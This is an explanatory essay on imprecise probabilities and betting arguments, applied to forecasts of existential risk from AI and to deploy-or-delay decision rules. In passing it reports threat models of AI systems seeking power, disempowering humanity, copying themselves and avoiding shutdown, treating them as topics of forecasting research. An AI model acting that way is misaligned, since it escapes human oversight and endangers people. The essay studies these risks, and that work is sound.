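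Elga then rejects several rules that would prevent the double refusal. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45, which would make a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45. Elga doubts that evidence too thin to fix an exact credence could fix an exact price. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that the midpoint rule can also produce bets that no rational person with precise credences would make. Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses is true, that a person's credence in each ranges from 0 to 1, and that a ticket on each pays $1 if that hypothesis is true. Each midpoint is 0.5, so if she considers the tickets separately, she will pay up to $1.50 for all three, which together pay only $1.

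A second proposal is that acting narrows a person's credence, so that refusing A leaves only the functions that favour refusing it. Elga replies that someone unsure about the weather would then become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of sunshine by putting on a suede jacket, even though her clothes are no evidence about the weather.

Two other proposals require Sally's later choices to fit her earlier ones, either because she made a plan or because a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice is acceptable on its own. Elga compares a situation in which Sally has refused A and now considers B with one in which she was never offered A. Her beliefs are the same in both, and so are the possible payoffs from B, which are all she cares about. He concludes that B can't be optional in one and compulsory in the other.

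### Looking ahead to the second bet

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions. For example, the person can predict their second choice before making the first. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through this reply for someone who uses maxmin expected utility and whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

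| First choice | Lowest expected value if she then accepts B | Lowest expected value if she then refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A | +$5 | −$5 |
| Refuse A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will accept B if she accepts A, and refuse it otherwise. She can work this out in advance, so her first decision is between a sure five dollars and nothing, and she accepts both bets. The rule also passes the Sally test, because someone who has refused A treats B as she would if it were the only offer.

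Elga conceded in his errata that maxmin expected utility escapes his argument, but pointed out that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler makes explicit that this reply requires the person to be certain that she will choose rationally later, keep the same credences and remember her first choice. Let a be the lowest probability that any function in her set gives to H. If a is above 0.4, bet B has a positive expected value under every function, so she will accept it even after refusing A. If a is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most zero, while that of accepting A is at least five dollars, so she will accept A. Either way, she accepts at least one bet.

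Chandler also proves that E-admissibility fails under the same conditions. Suppose that one function in the agent's set is certain of H and another is certain that H is false. After either first choice, the rule permits her to accept or refuse B, so she may think herself equally likely to do either. By the function that is certain of H, refusing A then has an expected value of $7.50 and accepting A has an expected value of −$2.50. The rule therefore permits her to refuse A and later to refuse B as well.

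### Can she predict her own choices?

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences usually can't predict their own bets. Suppose someone's credence in rain is between 0.1 and 0.8, and she is offered a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. She will reliably buy it for less than 10 cents and refuse it for more than 80. At 45 cents, her choice may depend on a passing mood or a coin toss, and she might choose differently if she got the same offer five minutes later.

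If an agent's choice about bet B will depend on a whim, she can't use it to decide about bet A. Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that allows for unstable betting and still makes it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets. She thinks the proposals about plans and sequences could meet this stronger challenge if someone can answer Elga's objections to them.

Mahtani describes real indecision well, but a person or institution would become predictable by adopting a rule of choice that determines what to do at prices where they would otherwise waver. The rule must then fix an answer to every bet, though, and part of the appeal of imprecise credences was that thin evidence doesn't seem to settle how to bet at 45 cents.

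Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. This is appealing because, on every acceptable way of making a vague credence exact, Sally should accept at least one bet, although which one varies. It could therefore be definitely true that she should accept at least one, without there being a definite answer about either bet alone. This still leaves open what she should do about B after she has refused A.

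### Sud's rule and the six doors

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to keep single bets optional while ruling out refusing both. Under his rule, a person considers which complete sequences of choices she now finds acceptable. If some first choice guarantees an acceptable sequence whatever she does later, she must not make a first choice that could lead to an unacceptable one. Accepting A guarantees that she ends up with at least one bet, so she must accept it. If A were the only offer, she could refuse it. The rule doesn't depend on past choices, so it also passes the Sally test.

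Sud proves that, under the same conditions, this rule works for any finite series of choices between two bets on a single proposition. He then repairs Elga's argument with a game in which a contestant picks one of doors 1 to 3, and afterwards one of doors 4 to 6. The table gives the total winnings in dollars, first if H is true and then if H is false.

| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
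| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

The contestant's credence in H ranges from 0 to 1, so a permissive rule allows any door in the second round. Every door in the first round can now lead to a bad combination, so the contestant can't protect himself by choosing the first door carefully. Whether or not H is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6.

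The repaired puzzle is a serious problem for permissive rules but not for maxmin expected utility. A contestant who follows maxmin expected utility will choose door 6 in the second round whatever he chose in the first. He can predict this, so he starts with door 3, which guarantees him at least nine dollars.

Sud credits a simpler case to Seamus Bradley. A person can't rank two bets. She must add a small bonus to one of them and then choose between them. A permissive rule lets her add the bonus to the first bet and then take the second, even though she could have had the second with the bonus.

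### The 2026 forum exchange

In July 2026 Vasco Grilo, who thinks that credences should be precise, started a discussion of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, Michael St Jules, defended imprecise credences by reasoning backwards from the second bet. If the agent refuses A and can't be sure she will accept B, she might end up refusing both, which she can rule out by accepting A. St Jules concluded that she should accept A. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave her free to refuse it, and St Jules answered that they leave her free only when A is the only bet offered.

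This is close to Sud's rule and depends on a similar extra principle. Accepting A can turn out worse than refusing it. If she accepts A, then refuses B, and H is true, she loses ten dollars, whereas she would have lost nothing by refusing both. St Jules proposes ignoring comparisons with no clear winner and deciding by the rest. That is reasonable here, but in the six-door game every first choice risks a bad combination, so the proposal gives less guidance.

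Evan LaForge, another commenter, treated the whole problem as a single choice among four plans: A alone, B alone, both or neither. "Both" beats "neither" whether or not H is true, so she can rule out "neither" without consulting her credences. If she then chooses B alone, carrying out that plan requires her to accept B after refusing A. This brings back Elga's question of why a past refusal should matter to someone who cares only about money.

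A commenter called simon, after working through the issue with an AI model, connected this question to a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Roughly, if a person treats a series of choices as one choice among complete plans, always carries out her plan, and never lets past options affect what is rational now, and she does this in every possible decision problem, then she must behave as if she were maximising expected utility with precise probabilities. So someone who adopts LaForge's solution has to reject one of these conditions. The natural one to reject is the condition about past options, but Sally's case is an argument for keeping it.

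The exchange leaves defenders of imprecise credences with three options. They can settle every decision with a rule such as maxmin expected utility, let earlier choices constrain later ones, or accept that a rational person sometimes gives up a sure gain. Each option has a drawback. But even if all three were unacceptable, that alone wouldn't show that the evidence about H supports an exact credence. Sud describes an argument by Jonathan Weisberg against this inference. A Dutch book exposes a conflict between a precise person's judgments about which bets are fair, but an imprecise person may have made no such judgments, so her bets don't reveal the same conflict in her beliefs.

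### Are precise credences more accurate?

Another argument for precision is based only on how close credences come to the truth, not on betting. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, gives a credence c in H a penalty of (1 − c)² if H is true and c² if H is false.

Suppose a measure also gives each imprecise credence a single penalty in each case. A particular range might get 0.36 if H is true and 0.30 if H is false. A precise credence of 0.4 gets 0.36 and 0.16, so it is equally accurate if H is true and more accurate if H is false. If we lowered the range's second penalty below 0.16 to prevent this, a credence of 0.4 would never be more accurate than the range and would sometimes be less accurate. By this measure, 0.4 would then be a mistake even for someone who knew that the chance of H was exactly 0.4. The same reasoning works for any other pair of penalties between 0 and 1,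 so no imprecise credence does better than every precise one unless the measure rules out some precise credences that are clearly reasonable.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives a single number can always make a person's own imprecise credence the uniquely best one for her to report. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), Miriam Schoenfield argued that, under plausible conditions on measures of accuracy, someone who cares only about accuracy can't be required to have imprecise credences. She found it hard to justify even permitting them on grounds of accuracy alone.

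One reply is that the inaccuracy of an imprecise credence need not be a single number either. If we score every credence from 0.1 to 0.8 separately, the penalties run from 0.04 to 0.81 if H is true and from 0.01 to 0.64 if H is false. The penalties for an exact credence of 0.4 fall within these ranges, so neither credence is clearly more accurate. Seidenfeld and his colleagues themselves constructed a rule that uses more than one number and does reward people for reporting their own imprecise credences.

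Another reply is that rational belief has to fit the evidence as well as be accurate. Schoenfield allows that if imprecise credences are rational in the cases their defenders describe, then rationality can require more than an interest in accuracy would. The replacement credence of 0.4 shows why someone might give this reply. We found it from the penalties alone, without any evidence about H, and a different measure could have led to a different number. The argument gives a good reason to think that precision doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't identify a number that the evidence supports.

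### One cent against a billion dollars

Suppose someone says she has no probability that advanced AI will have good goals. A challenger might ask whether she would risk one cent to win a billion dollars if the AI's goals turn out to be good. Almost anyone would, and the challenger concludes that she has a probability after all.

For someone with a precise credence p, the bet is worth accepting if

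p × 1,000,000,000 > (1 − p) × 0.01

which means that p is greater than about one in 100 billion. Accepting the bet therefore reveals a lower bound on p and nothing else. Credences of 0.001 and 0.999 both pass the test, and so does a range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bets at less extreme odds reveal more, as long as every dollar is equally valuable to her.

| Bet she accepts | What it reveals about her credence in a good outcome |
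|---|---|
| Risk 1 cent to win $1 billion if the outcome is good | Above 0.00000000001 |
| Risk $10 to win $90 if the outcome is good | Above 0.1 |
| Risk $20 to win $80 if the outcome is bad | Below 0.8 |

To get a single number, the challenger has to keep changing the odds until the bettor's lower and upper bounds meet. They will meet if the bettor has one price for both buying and selling, but the Dutch book argument assumes that she does. If she won't risk $45 to win $55 on a good outcome, or $55 to win $45 on a bad one, her bounds stay apart. The challenger could force her to take one side at every price and record where she switches, but Mahtani's point about unstable betting applies here too. She might switch at 45 cents today and 60 cents tomorrow with the same evidence.

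Even the bound depends on how she makes decisions. If she follows maxmin expected utility, accepting the one-cent bet shows that every probability function in her set gives a good outcome a probability above one in 100 billion. If she follows E-admissibility, accepting the bet shows only that at least one function gives a good outcome about that probability or higher.

The challenge does work against someone who claims to be completely ignorant. If her credence in a good outcome ranges from 0 to 1 and she follows maxmin expected utility, she must turn down the billion-dollar bet, because its lowest expected value is a loss of one cent. If she would accept it without hesitation, either her credence range is narrower or she doesn't follow that rule.

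Someone may also refuse to bet on an AI catastrophe because of what she thinks money would be worth afterwards, so her refusal may reveal very little about how likely she thinks the catastrophe is. A ticket that pays out only if everyone dies is worth nothing to its owner, even if she is nearly certain that everyone will die. Less extreme disasters could still make money much less useful or leave no one able to pay.

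## Do published probabilities about AI goals carry information?

Researchers and forecasters often publish exact probabilities of an AI catastrophe, usually without betting on them. These probabilities carry information about AI goals only to the extent that the people publishing them would have given different numbers if those goals were different. Suppose an observer has a credence of 0.1 that a future system will have a harmful goal, and then hears an expert put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. If experts would give that figure 50 per cent of the time when the goal was going to be harmful, and 40 per cent of the time when it wasn't, her credence should rise only to about 0.12.

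### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the world strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive ones that would.
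4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over a trillion dollars' worth, because of problems with their objectives.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He gave each premise a rough credence and arrived at an overall probability of about 5 per cent, which he called "highly-unstable". A year later he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent.

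Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them without treating the premises as independent. Someone who forgets this condition can get a much lower answer. If two premises each have a probability of 0.6, but the second has a probability of 0.9 when the first is true, the probability that both are true is 0.54, whereas multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives 0.36. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

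Small changes to the premises' probabilities greatly change their product. As an illustration, six premises at 0.6 each also give about 5 per cent.

| Credence in each of six premises | Probability that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 2.8% to 7.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.6% to 11.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4% to 26% |

Carlsmith doubled his result, and raising every credence from 0.6 to just over 0.68 would be enough to do this. A product reaches either end of its range only if all the credences are at their lowest or all are at their highest. If errors in the six credences were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, so a product near either end would be unlikely. But someone who is too pessimistic about how training shapes goals will probably be too pessimistic about several premises at once.

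Carlsmith's 25 per cent for scheming is closer to a probability about goals, but it was a gut estimate. The six-premise figure also rests on such judgments, but it lets a critic see which premise she disagrees with.

### A tournament and a longer argument

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

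*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the tournament's forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave figures from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of superforecasters said 1 per cent or less.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up study in which 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it worked together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.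 Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The gap closed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Not all of this change was due to arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

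Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluation group such as METR would report by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

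Among other things, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. They also started from different generalisations. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Knight would have expected loose reference classes like these, and the participants had no agreed way to choose between them.

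Averaging the groups' answers doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 per cent. Bates faced a similar choice in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* when combining uncertain estimates of the steps to catastrophe. Bates put the overall risk at about 1.6 per cent and concluded that we probably live in a world where it is below 3 per cent. In a forum discussion of the paper, one participant thought the case for geometric averaging was overconfident, and another conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for ordinary averages.

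For someone who assigns probabilities to these possible worlds, expected utility depends on the simple average of the risks. If nine worlds in ten have a 1 per cent risk and the tenth has a 50 per cent risk, the risk is probably very low, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 5.9 per cent.

### What a single number leaves out

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that no one has seen. The known star supports a confidence of 1/6 that a star will come up. Up to four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones would give a single probability of 1/3.

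In this example, 1/6 and 4/6 are also the lower and upper probabilities if the credal set allows every possible marking of the unseen faces. Lohn warns that the two measures don't always behave like bounds on a probability, particularly after someone combines conflicting testimony.

Lohn then shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could in principle agree about the evidence for catastrophe, even though their starting medians differed by a factor of 250. Lohn takes the stated probability to be C/(C + N), where C is the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, N is the strength of the evidence against it, and the rest is ignorance.

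| | For catastrophe | Against catastrophe | Ignorance | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

On these invented figures, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that no one asked the groups about this, and thinks their stated reasons suggest that they did disagree about the evidence in favour. The formula is also a strong assumption. It ignores how much an expert doesn't know, so one who knows almost nothing can get the same probability as one who knows a great deal. Asking the extra questions would at least distinguish those experts, although their answers would still be subjective.

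### Catastrophes and goals

The most recent large survey concerns less extreme outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. For 18 of the 24 risks considered, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome over the following five years was at least 10 per cent if organisations and governments took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average was still above 5 per cent for all 24 risks.

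"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The highest figure that Saeri and colleagues highlight, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from malicious people and accidents as well as from misaligned systems. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. It would narrow if more experts took part, even if none of them knew any more about AI. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

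| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | Final medians of 0.12% and 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years from late 2025 | Mean of 21.5% |

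None of these is the probability that an AI will have a particular goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals from the claims that these systems will seek power, that they will disempower humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Someone could be nearly certain of the first claim but think catastrophe unlikely because they expect people to notice and correct the problem.

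An estimate like Carlsmith's does imply a lower bound on the probability that some deployed system has harmful objectives. In his argument, catastrophe requires such a system, so anyone who accepts his 5 per cent estimate for catastrophe must put that probability somewhere between 5 and 100 per cent. The bound applies to all deployed systems taken together, not to each one. If developers deploy a hundred systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of having harmful objectives, the probability that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

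The survey gives no such bound for most of its risks, because people can cause many of the harms by misusing AI. The experts also assessed a more relevant risk, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But they estimated how much harm this would cause, and an expert who expects such goals to be common could still expect the harm to be small.

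### The case that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. She can count similar past events, but there are none. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. She can calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Or she can rely on her own judgment and point to her track record.

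Track records are of little help in judging forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never reports anything below 1 per cent. The second could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95 per cent chance of a better Brier score.

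The trillion figure depends on the forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. That is far more than any tournament on existential risk could supply, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and then spend time with others who share their worry. Another, weaker reason they give concerns the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns probability 0 to something that happens, so they say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But as they explain in a footnote, such a score rewards her for reporting the mean. If she gives equal weight to 0.1 and 10 per cent,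 the mean is about 5 per cent, which is also the correct probability given those weights.

One reply is that people can report beliefs about one-off events, such as Greece leaving the eurozone, and that policy decisions rest on such beliefs, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They don't object to such probabilities in principle, and they describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. But they claim that human extinction from AI is much further from past experience than anything geopolitical forecasters have predicted.

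Carlsmith replies to sceptics about long-term forecasting that our actions will often express bets about the future even if we refuse to forecast it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if no one can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and it gives no reason to think that the risk is small. Their argument does show that the figures of 0.38 and 3 per cent are not measurements.

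### What the study of precision tested

The best evidence for giving exact numbers comes from international politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) examined whether numerical estimates add anything useful to phrases such as "likely". As an example of how words can be misunderstood, they cite a general named Gray, who in 1977 still regretted not insisting on figures in a military assessment because others had misread what the Joint Chiefs of Staff meant by "fair".

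Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the level of precision of common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

The Brier score shows why this is informative. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster reports r, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

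Suppose a forecaster says 0.03, and we round this to 0.1, the midpoint of a category from 0 to 0.2. If 0.03 was correct, rounding adds 0.0049 to her expected penalty. If her exact figure was noise and the true probability was 0.1, rounding reduces the penalty by the same amount. So if rounding consistently makes forecasts less accurate, the finer distinctions tracked real differences between events.

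This result refutes the general claim that exact probabilities for complicated political events are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence against imprecise credences. Scoring a category requires choosing a number for it, so the test compares fine numbers with coarse ones rather than numbers with ranges. A person with a credal set can accept the result and conclude that good geopolitical forecasters should have narrow ranges.

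Extending the result to AI goals is harder because the test needs many questions with known answers. A forecast about 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and no one would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. We might never establish a system's final goal, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. To get around the delay, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But where there is little evidence to find, they expect participants to copy published medians, so their forecasts would give us information about other forecasters and not about AI.

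The tournament's first results offer a partial test. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. These four misses are not independent, since one mistake about the pace of progress could produce them all.

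Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use accuracy scores to choose between a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent and one who says 20 per cent. The estimates do carry information about what the forecasters believe, and coarse wording would hide much of it. A single category from 0 to 20 per cent would include both estimates.

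### The next thousand years

In an online discussion of imprecise probabilities, a critic of precise credences asked an opponent for his prior probability that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence originating on Earth will have values close to those of people alive today. The critic also asked why that prior should be the only accurate representation of what the opponent knew. The opponent gave no number. He replied that imprecise probabilities complicate Bayesian reasoning for no compelling reason, and that the two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

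A third participant thought that, in practice, it need not matter whether an exact probability doesn't exist or just can't be determined, the question on which Keynes and Ramsey disagreed. In either case, the participant would treat the failure to give a unique prior like an imprecise probability and avoid committing permanently to any one prior.

In the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters for the probability that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent, far closer together than their answers for 2100. The medians alone can't show whether both groups had seen something about the long-term future that their disagreement about 2100 concealed, or whether they knew very little and chose similar numbers in the middle of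 the scale. Many participants said that they had no confident predictions about such distant events.

A similar dispute arose in a discussion of *AI 2027*, a scenario describing rapid progress towards superintelligence. One side argued that events can be more or less unprecedented, and that forecasters have coped reasonably well with increasingly unprecedented ones. A defender of imprecision agreed that this is a matter of degree and concluded that credences should become gradually less precise as events become less familiar. The defender argued that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them, and that forecasters get hardly any feedback on questions about superintelligence. The first side complained that someone who won't even state a median isn't giving a probability at all.

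Defenders of imprecise probabilities, then, want a reason to think that intuitions about superintelligence are accurate to within a few percentage points. Success in forecasting elections or the behavior of weaker AI systems would be some evidence, but it leaves open how far that success extends. Defenders of precise probabilities want a positive reason to add sets of probabilities to a method that already works elsewhere, and they don't think the difficulty of choosing a prior is one.

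More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. If the forecasters who do best on them share a view about long-term risk, that would be the first evidence from a track record that favours one published estimate over another. But their record would cover only events less than a decade ahead, and the two sides would disagree about how relevant it is to the goals of a superintelligence.

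## How should one choose when probabilities are imprecise?

Developers and governments have to decide what to do with AI systems before anyone can score those forecasts. Someone with a single probability function can choose the option with the highest expected utility. For someone with a credal set, each option has an expected utility under each function in the set, and the resulting ranges often overlap. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

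### Deploy or delay?

Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy a new system. Deploying it yields a utility of 100 if its goals are acceptable and −200 if they aren't. Delaying yields 20 either way. If p is the probability that the goals are acceptable, the expected utility of deploying is

100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 200

The expected value of deploying is greater than 20, the value of delaying, when p is above 220/300, or about 0.73. A developer with a precise credence therefore deploys if p is 0.74 and delays if it is 0.73. A small error in p near the threshold makes little difference, since at 0.74 deploying is worth 22 and delaying 20.

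Now suppose p ranges from 0.29 to 0.75, as it did for the three priors on the weight a system gives to human welfare. The expected utility of deploying then ranges from −113 to 25. Five rules apply to this choice as follows:

- Maxmin expected utility: the lowest expected utility is −113 for deploying and 20 for delaying, so the developer delays.
- The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: give an option's highest expected utility a weight of α and its lowest a weight of 1 − α. Deploying scores 25α − 113(1 − α), which exceeds 20 only if α is above about 0.96.
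- Minimax regret: for each function in the set, an option's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available. Choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is 133 for deploying and 5 for delaying, so the developer delays.
- E-admissibility: deploying has the highest expected utility if p is 0.75 and delaying has it if p is 0.29, so she may do either.
- Maximality: choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected utility under every function. Neither option beats the other throughout the range, so again she may do either.

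Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all exclude an option if another has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. All three also reduce to maximising expected utility when the set contains only one function.

### A coin that separates the rules

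With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example with six options in which they differ. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. The table omits two of the options because each is worse than some other option at every probability in the range.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
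|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

B is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, C is best if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and A is best if it is above 2/3. Troffaes concludes that someone who picks an arbitrary probability from the range and maximises expected utility will make a choice that isn't robust.

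Maxmin and minimax regret both lead to D, while the Hurwicz rule leads to C if α is 0.5 and to B if α is 1. A, B and C are E-admissible. D isn't, because at every probability some other option is better, but it is maximal, because no single option is better at all of them. This looks like a weakness in maximality, because choosing B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 on either heads or tails, which is better than D whatever the coin's bias.

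Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also release the system without restrictions, which would yield 640 if its goals are acceptable and −1,120 if they aren't. At p = 0.75 that release has an expected utility of 200, so the maximum regret is now 175 for ordinary deployment and 180 for delay. The unrestricted release has a maximum regret of about 630, so she would reject it, but its availability makes her deploy instead of delaying.

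### The axioms behind maxmin

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maxmin expected utility a foundation similar to Savage's for expected utility. They started from conditions on a person's preferences between acts and proved that anyone who meets those conditions ranks each act f by

min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C

where u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability functions. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine C uniquely.

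Two of the conditions distinguish their theory from the standard one. Under the usual independence axiom, if she prefers f to g, she should also prefer a mixture of f and any third act h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h gives the same result in every state, because an act whose result varies could hedge g but not f, which would be a reason to change the preference. They also require uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow gives a known one-third chance of winning, which she may prefer to either bet alone.

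The theorem shows that maxmin is a coherent way to choose. But the set C need not describe what she believes, because someone with precise credences might make the same choices, as with Ellsberg's urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, assume that her preferences are complete.

### Is maxmin too pessimistic?

Maxmin ranks each option only by its lowest expected utility across the priors. If the top of the developer's range rose from 0.75 to 0.99, the highest expected utility of deploying would rise from 25 to 97, but she would still delay.

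In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) argues that the rule doesn't even provide the caution that attracts people to it. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 | Win $10 |

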